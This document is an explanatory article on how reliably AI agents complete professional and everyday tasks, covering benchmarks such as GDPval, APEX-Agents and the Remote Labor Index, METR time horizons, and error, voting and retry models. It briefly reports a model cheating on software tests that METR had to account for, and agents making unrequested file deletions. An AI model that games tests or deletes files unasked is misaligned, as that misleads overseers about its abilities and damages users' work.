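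The models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones know more medicine and may also ask better questions. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra asks specific questions when the answer could change the outcome. It reports that the model scored 63.4% on the health benchmark HealthBench Professional, compared with 52.1% to 60.9% for five other recent models. The benchmark scores what the model writes, so it doesn't measure whether a worried person would describe the right symptoms or follow the right advice. Participants in the Oxford trial had trouble with both.

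### Documents that professionals prefer

The most favourable comparison with professionals comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced people in 44 occupations, from nurses to estate agents, wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. A model receives a request, often with files, and must produce a finished document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar product.

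Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The comparisons covered 220 of the tasks and took more than an hour each on average. The experts could sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

On GDPval, the best model in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. That figure is probably out of date, but OpenAI's September comparison table for Astra leaves out GDPval, so it has no newer score.

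A preference score doesn't measure reliability. If an expert slightly prefers the professional's layout, the model loses, even though its work may be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to judge a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 3% of cases, they judged that the work would be catastrophic in real use, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 26% or so, they judged it unfit for use. In 23%, they thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

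GPT-5 beat the professional 39% of the time, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. By these figures, at most 18% of its work was unusable (0.61 × 0.29) and at most 2% was catastrophic. Someone who delegated one such task a week could expect up to one catastrophe a year. Newer models are surely better, but we can't tell by how much from a win rate of 74%, because it doesn't measure how bad the losses were. The experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work in the same way, so there is no human rate to compare with the 2%.

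Checking takes up much of the time that a model saves. The paper estimates that GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional. A professional would also have to review the result, which took 109 minutes on average, and redo the whole task if the model's version was worse. With review and rework included, the work went only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate and the same review time, it would go about 1.5 times faster.

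GDPval's requests also supply much of the information that a professional would normally have to notice or ask for. The experts who graded the work rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. This is direct evidence that performance on well-specified tasks doesn't fully carry over to vaguer ones, though it comes from only one model, which newer ones have since replaced.

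### Finding the right file

In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor, the model has to find the relevant material itself. Teams of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent 5 to 10 days on each of 33 imaginary projects, sending emails, building spreadsheets and writing reports. This left an average of 166 files per project. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that use those files, and estimated that each would take a colleague just under two hours.

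In one short task, an agent has to calculate the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings per share, using the share price implied by a specified financial model and the earnings from accounts with a specified date. The calculation is a single division, but an agent can still fail by opening an older version of the accounts or taking the wrong earnings figure.

Each task has between one and ten criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Eight models each attempted every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 performed best.

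| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Consistency gap at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 29.0 points |

Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks on every run, failed 63.3% on every run and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had the same 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once. Most of its failures were therefore consistent, and trying again would not have helped. On average it met 39.5% of the criteria for a task, so some of the failed work could still have been useful as a draft.

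The automatic judge was more reliable than ShellBench's, agreeing with human graders on 98.5% of 747 decisions, perhaps because many criteria require only one number or fact. Unrequested deletions, which would be a serious failure in an office, occurred in only 36 of 30,720 runs.

The task writers saw the answers of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while they worked, so they could make the tasks harder for those models. All three scored about 18%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers did not use, scored 23% to 24%. This process may have lowered the first three scores by a few points, although Grok 4, which the writers also did not use, scored only 15.2%.

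By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect the harness lowers models' scores, because it gives them dozens of unfamiliar tools for jobs they could do with ordinary code. Researchers who use their own harness can get quite different results. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) says its scores on the same tasks aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses the highest reasoning settings and a later version of the software.

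Professionals who had not written the tasks worked through 96 of them, mainly to check that the tasks were possible and the rubrics fair. They found minor problems in about one in ten, and the researchers fixed those problems. However, the results table has no human pass rate, and a busy junior banker would also miss some criteria some of the time.

### Work that a client would accept

The hardest of these tests uses real freelance jobs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought or got permission to use 240 completed projects, mostly from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5.

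An agent gets the client's original brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%.

People without any expertise could have spotted many of the early failures. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, drew a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next, or handed over files that wouldn't open. About 36% of the submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or otherwise unusable files.

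Scores rose quickly in 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% as the top score in July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had then judged only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects, because the American government had restricted access to the model. The July copy of the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also shows 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. It doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

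The harness accounts for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the early agents had at most an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 could also spend $150 per project, three times as much as the other two models. But better conditions alone can't explain the change, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the researchers had improved the software and extended the time limit.

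Human evaluation was essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on older models. This judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to see this.

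Research is harder still to specify in advance. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In its two case studies, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to satisfy. Still, the contrast between the completed engineering and the rejected results is informative, because running a program exposes many of its mistakes but doesn't show whether an experiment answers the research question.

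### Why the results differ so much

A single model can nearly match professionals on one of these tests and fail most of another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents. It had no official GDPval score, but it beat GPT-5.2 on an independent version of that test, so Brand and Burnham thought it might score above 74% on GDPval.

| Benchmark | Average time for a person | What counts as success | Top score |
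|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | An expert prefers the model's work or finds it equally good | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | About 2 hours | The work meets every criterion | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Task length explains little of this. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but models score far lower on it than on GDPval. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and got worse as tasks grew longer. On the Remote Labor Index, models didn't succeed less often on projects that took people longer. This is a problem for estimates of a model's time horizon, which assume that success falls as tasks get longer.

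The type of product matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work. Humanity's First Exam found the same weakness with visual material on a much smaller scale, as most of the remaining mistakes involved misreading a picture. An agent that can't see drawings accurately can't check the ones it makes.

The material that comes with a task matters too. GDPval supplies little more than the model needs, while APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with old drafts and unrelated projects. Opus 4.6 had to search for files only in APEX-Agents, and that included deciding which of two conflicting files to believe. Finally, the scoring rules differ. In GDPval, a document with one wrong figure can still win the comparison if the professional's version is dull or also has a mistake, but the same figure would fail an APEX-Agents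 task.

All three benchmarks give the model one fixed request and leave out an important part of professional work, which is asking the client what they want and getting comments on a draft. This probably lowers scores when a request is ambiguous, because the model can't ask what it means, and raises them when somebody has already removed the ambiguity. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would show that models are good assistants for separate tasks, but not that they could replace people in whole jobs.

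### One general ability or many separate ones

One reading of this evidence is that models have something like a general ability, so a model with higher exam scores will usually be better at everything else too. The other emphasizes jaggedness, where a model does well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder. On that reading, anyone who relies on an average score will miss the tasks the model does poorly.

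Good evidence suggests that language models have a general ability. Epoch AI has found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in different subjects, and that one underlying factor accounts for much of the variation. It uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single index. Progress on professional work also looks broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found mostly gradual improvement across the range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could address in text, so it left out much of the visual and interactive work where models are weakest.

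A correlation between benchmarks doesn't settle the matter, because it ignores how low the scores are. Write a model's score on a task as

score = a + b·g + e

where g is the model's general ability, a is how well a model of average ability does on the task, b is how much the score rises with ability, and e is whatever the general ability doesn't explain. Suppose three generations of a model score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and 20%, 30% and 40% on errands. The correlation is perfect, because both scores rise by ten points each time. The newest model still fails 60% of the errands. People's scores would also follow such a formula, but with a much higher a for errands, since most adults who can't pass the exam can book a dentist. Models can therefore have a general ability and be jagged at the same time.

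The leftover term e also matters, especially when buyers compare models of similar overall strength. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 and GPT-6 Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks. But on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Sol scored 18.1% and Astra 41.4%. On a test of reading printed music for string quartets, Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and Astra 0.84. OpenAI selected these benchmarks for a product launch, so they probably show larger improvements than a random selection would, but they still show that models with nearly the same average can differ widely on individual tests.

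Models show similar weaknesses on the Remote Labor Index. According to the Center for AI Safety, they take minutes to finish some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours, but still can't do some things that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving video game.

#### Measuring the low points

A more detailed description than a single average score might satisfy both sides. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate how much each question demands of several abilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. They then estimate the level of each demand that a model can handle. The scales can be used to predict how a model will do on an unfamiliar question and to show that two questions from the same exam test different things. They still depend on someone recognising what a task demands, and that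 person may overlook, for example, that a restaurant booking depends on an email nobody thought to include.

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index instead. They express each score in standard deviations from the human average, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the results. A model that is equally good or bad at everything gets zero. In their example with two benchmarks, Gemini's jaggedness fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between versions 2.5 and 3.

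The jaggedness index measures how uneven a model's scores are, but it doesn't show which tasks the model does badly. A model that scored two standard deviations above the human average on 19 tasks and two below it on the twentieth would have an average of 1.8 and an index of 0.87. So would a model that scored 0.93 on half the tasks and 2.67 on the other half. The second model would be better than the average person at every task, but the first would be far worse than most people at one, which might be a routine task such as checking a calendar for clashes. A buyer would need the full list of scores to tell the two models apart.

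#### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A fair test would first estimate each model's general ability from exams, then use it to predict the model's success on everyday tasks. It would be most useful to compare models of similar overall ability, since any measure will rank a 2026 model above one from 2023. If general ability matters most, the predictions should be nearly right and the remaining errors should look random. If jaggedness matters more, models should fall well short of the predictions on particular kinds of task, and do so again when somebody repeats the test.

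Measuring how common a model's low points are would take a large random sample of real requests. Humanity's Last Exam and APEX-Agents favour tasks that models got wrong, which helps find low points but doesn't show how common they are. If 1% of ordinary errands are low points for a model, a tester needs about 300 random errands for a 95% chance of including at least one, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The tester would also have to run each errand several times to tell a lasting weakness from an occasional slip.

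People should attempt the same exams and errands under the same rubrics. That would show how closely people's exam scores match their performance on errands, and whether the tasks a model seems weak at are also harder for people than assumed. The second question is worth checking because raters on Humanity's First Exam got some supposedly obvious questions wrong.

The most direct evidence would come from giving a copy of a model extra training on exam questions alone, then comparing it with the original on exams and errands. If the copy did better on both, exam scores would reflect an ability that carries over to other work. If it did better only on exams, the higher score would reflect exam preparation, and buyers would have no reason to trust the copy with work they wouldn't give the original.

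## Mathematical models of how errors add up

A model can answer exam questions well one at a time and still fail at a job that strings many of them together, because a single mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task has n steps and each goes right with probability p, independently of the others. If the task succeeds only when every step goes right, then

chance of success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. The gain of 0.9 percentage points per step would barely show on a benchmark of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

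The formula also gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%. Solving p^n = 1/2 gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Most errands are shorter than that. If booking a dentist's appointment takes eight decisions, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time will succeed 92% of the time. At 95% per decision, the success rate falls to 66%. These figures depend on what counts as a decision, though, and few errands divide neatly into equal steps.

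### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, rather than by the number of steps. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that human time, no matter how far it has got.

Let S(t) be the chance of success on a task of length t. If the hazard rate is constant, getting through a task of length a + b is as likely as getting through a task of length a and then another of length b:

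S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

The only smooth, falling curves with this property are exponential ones. If h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

To find the longest task that an agent can complete with success rate q, set 2^(−t/h) equal to q and solve for t:

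t = h × log₂(1/q)

If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h × log₂(1.25), or 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h, or about h/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person seven minutes or less.

### How METR measures time horizons

Ord tested his model on data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). AI agents attempt each task several times, and a program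 marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

In a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is again the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). By adjusting β, METR can therefore fit any ratio between the two horizons, whereas the ratio is fixed in the half-life model.

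A time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### The shortfall at 80%

The half-life model's predictions were fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when Ord wrote, but much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results on the original, smaller task suite.

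| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

On a 27-minute task, the half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success. METR's curve gives it 80%, so Opus 4.5 fails about three times as often as the half-life model predicts. Its 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even with the low end of that range, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the 27 minutes from METR's curve, although the 27-minute figure has a margin of error too.

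The figures for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, are even less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 80% figure deserves caution because it comes from a secondary source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

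Other recent measurements have had similar problems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose official estimate is about 12 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

#### A falling hazard rate

One explanation for the shortfall is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the half-life model. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

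S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The curve fitted about as well as METR's, better for seven models and worse for seven.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he writes that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. But Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its k was similar to other models'. With k = 0.6, the Weibull curve would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, closer to 27 minutes but still well above it.

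The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Fitted exactly to the two reported figures for Opus 4.5, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds and the Weibull curve gives 2.5 seconds. The half-life model, which fits only the 50% figure, gives 4 minutes. None of these is a measurement of how reliably Opus 4.5 does small jobs.

#### Variation between tasks

The shortfall could also arise if the hazard rate is constant within each task but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 minutes on half the tasks of every length and 40 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be 80% on 29-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of just under three hours. The 50% horizon would then be six times the 80% horizon, whereas the half-life model predicts a ratio of about three when all tasks share one half-life.

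Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length vary a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of them. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found the same result on every run for 83% of the combinations of model and task. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and success depended only on task length.

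It is hard to establish from METR's curve that the hazard rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates could have produced the whole curve. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. The same curve is even compatible with a hazard rate that rises within each task.

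Repeated runs can help distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard rate is constant within tasks, and long tasks have the same mix of hazard rates as short ones, then two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard rate probably rises. Zhao found this pattern for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it appeared for nine of ten models in the main analysis, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

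There is no clear evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks, and only weak evidence that it rises. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the derivation, and its assumptions can't be verified from the data. A rising hazard rate could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Testing the same task at several lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

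#### The curve itself

Some of the shortfall may come from how METR fits its curve. The curve has only two parameters, so an unexpected failure on a very easy task makes the whole curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested the effect by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

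Errors in the human completion times also lower the 80% horizon. METR estimates that only 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly changes as the time they take humans increases from two to 30 minutes, then rises again. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon lies in this range, so a small change in its success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

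Another reanalysis shows how much horizon estimates depend on the method. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes a model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its chance on a task drawn at random. For a recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about five minutes for a random one. METR's own figure in that comparison was 42 minutes.

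METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the random-task definition, because it includes every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had also used that definition and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were far lower. The 50% horizon is safer for comparing models, but people who delegate work care more about the 80% horizon.

### Repairing errors and carrying them over

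All these models treat failure as final, but agents can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e and the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm. Over n steps, its chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Repairing half the errors raises this to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same success rate as making a tenth as many errors.

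Checking can also do damage. If the agent catches nine errors in ten but wrongly "corrects" one good step in 100, its error rate per step is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.09%

Its chance of success falls to 33%, slightly worse than with no checking. Repair also has to come before an action that can't be undone.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined failed agent runs. They found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions.

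People may still be better than language models at sustaining their success rate as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord writes that the half-life model would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but this looks like a mistake, because 12 hours is eight half-lives and his formula gives 2^(−8), or about 0.4%. People therefore exceeded the half-life model's prediction by even more than he claimed. He adds that the human figures combine people of different abilities, which would also make success fall more slowly than the model predicts.

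Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before each answer reduced it. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be weaker now.

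This carry-over lowers the success rate when errors can be repaired, but not when one error ruins the task, because then the task has already failed before the carry-over starts. For example, the agent with a 1% error rate that repairs nine errors in ten has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps. If its error rate rises to 5% after its first mistake, even a repaired one, that chance falls to 80%. A harness could limit this by removing repaired mistakes from the text the model reads next, though it might also remove something the agent needs.

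### What voting buys

Another way to reduce errors is to run the agent several times and take the most common answer. With three independent runs and two possible answers, the majority is right if at least two runs are right:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three independent runs vote on a decision and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which nearly halves the error rate. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting makes the more likely answer win more often, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong.

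Majority voting can lower an agent's average success rate even when that average is above 50%. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. Taking a majority vote of three attempts lowers the average to (100% + 35.2%)/2 = 67.6%. More votes would lower it further, towards 50%, because the majority would be wrong nearly every time on the harder half.

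Voting can still help with these tasks if there are many possible answers and the wrong ones rarely match. If no two wrong answers match and the agent picks at random when all three answers differ, a 40% success rate rises to 49.6%. But wrong answers often match. In the car-wash test, nearly all the models that got the answer wrong gave the same advice for the same reason.

Voting also changes nothing on tasks that an agent always passes or always fails. GPT-5 sometimes passes and sometimes fails about a third of tasks of around two hours. Even if it had an 80% chance of passing each of those, a majority vote over three runs would raise its overall success rate by only about three percentage points. The pattern is similar for errands. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra failed all three runs in about a quarter of its sets.

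### Retries need a check

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed at least once in three tries 99.2% of the time, if its runs are independent. But the user gets only one of the three results, so retrying achieves that rate only if something picks out a successful result whenever there is one.

Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

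pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If an agent gets 80% of its answers right (p = 0.8) and retries until a checker accepts one, the result depends on how well the checker tells right answers from wrong ones. When the checker accepts 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), 97.3% of accepted answers are right, and the agent needs about 1.35 tries on average. If the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, 87.8% of accepted answers are right. If it accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, the figure is 80%, so retrying doesn't improve accuracy.

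Even a good checker can't make an agent reliable if the agent is usually wrong. If the agent succeeds on only one try in ten, the checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 accepts as many wrong answers as right ones. The formula also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. This assumption fails if the checker always misses a particular error, because it will then accept that error every time the agent makes it.

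Running a program's tests is often a good way to check it. Some parts of an errand are just as easy to check. For example, a few lines of code can reject a proposed appointment that clashes with the calendar. But no program can test whether a friend would like a particular present. A second model can evaluate the choice, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first, as the AI manager did in Anthropic's shop.

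Repeated attempts at a task have to stop before taking any action. Voting among them is also difficult, because three sensible replies to an invitation may share no wording that could be counted as agreement.

### From software tasks to errands

The formulas in this section apply to any task that meets their assumptions, but METR's numbers come from its own tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on those tasks, so the half-life model predicts a 99% chance of success on a task that takes a person ten minutes. METR's shallower curve predicts about 93%. On the Mac errands in MacAgentBench, most of which probably take a person less than ten minutes, Opus 4.6 passed 73.7% of the time.

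In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for maths are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models have poor vision. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours would shrink to between three and seven minutes. An assistant that makes bookings through a website may have a horizon closer to a few minutes than to five hours.

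For some kinds of work, the time a person needs may not help predict whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found it a poor guide for video tasks and across a broad range of jobs. A quick errand, for example, can depend on one email that the agent never opens. METR's tasks, by contrast, come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can complete in real work there are much shorter than METR's chart implies. That work is research and engineering, so the data offers little direct evidence about errands, but the work is less tidy than METR's tasks.

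For short errands, the failures that matter most may have little to do with length. METR noticed that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, so it tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%. It based the cap on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 tries. Measuring an assistant's own ceiling on errands would take far more data than anyone has published. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly graded.

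## Whether the gap will last

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle tasks about ten times as long, so improvements that look small on a test could soon make assistants much more dependable. Several prominent researchers still expect the shortfall to last for years. Some of their arguments concern the transfer gap and others the consistency gap.

### Training where a program can check the answer

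Modern models go through two main kinds of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes so many attempts that the grader is usually a program. Models therefore get most of their practice on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

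Everyday judgement is harder to grade. A program can check whether an appointment clashes with the calendar, but not whether the user would happily move a lunch marked "tentative". Feedback on errands also comes slowly. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an agent might work at a computer for two hours before anyone can check the result. He also wrote that companies had a large collection of text to train models on, but have no similar collection of recorded computer use.

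Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the choice of training tasks helps explain why models' economic effect lags behind their test scores. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, from November 2025, he described to Patel a familiar problem with coding models. A user asks the model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains. Sutskever suspects that companies, perhaps unintentionally, design training tasks to resemble the tests they want a new model to do well on. If the skills carry over poorly to other work, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

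Sutskever compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so.

He offered this as a possible explanation and gave no measurements. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is evidence against the idea that they have merely crammed. AI companies' revenues have also grown a great deal since he spoke, so the economic effect is no longer as far behind. But revenue doesn't measure how well assistants handle errands, and a model with general ability can still do much worse on errands than on exams. His explanation also applies only to the transfer gap, because ten thousand hours of practice would probably make a model very consistent on the tasks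 it practised.

### Practising on simulated errands

Developers have begun to build errands for models to practise on. In *Claw-Anything* (2026), a language model simulates the digital life of an invented person, starting from a short description and adding events round by round. Some rounds plant a conflict, such as two records that disagree, and others add clutter, such as deleted notes and abandoned drafts. The simulator then writes a request for the agent, a reference solution and a checker. Because the simulator planted the relevant facts, it can give the checker information that the agent has to find.

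The resulting benchmark has 200 tasks that people verified. On average, a task comes with about 190,000 words of records and involves ten services, such as email and calendars. The records cover more than three months. A quarter of the tasks also require the agent to use a simulated phone.

The researchers generated another 2,000 environments for training, collected 1,500 successful runs in them, and trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate those runs. The table compares it with two larger models.

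| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Consistency gap at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 9.8% | 19.0% | 2.0% | 17.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 33.5% | 52.0% | 15.5% | 36.5 points |
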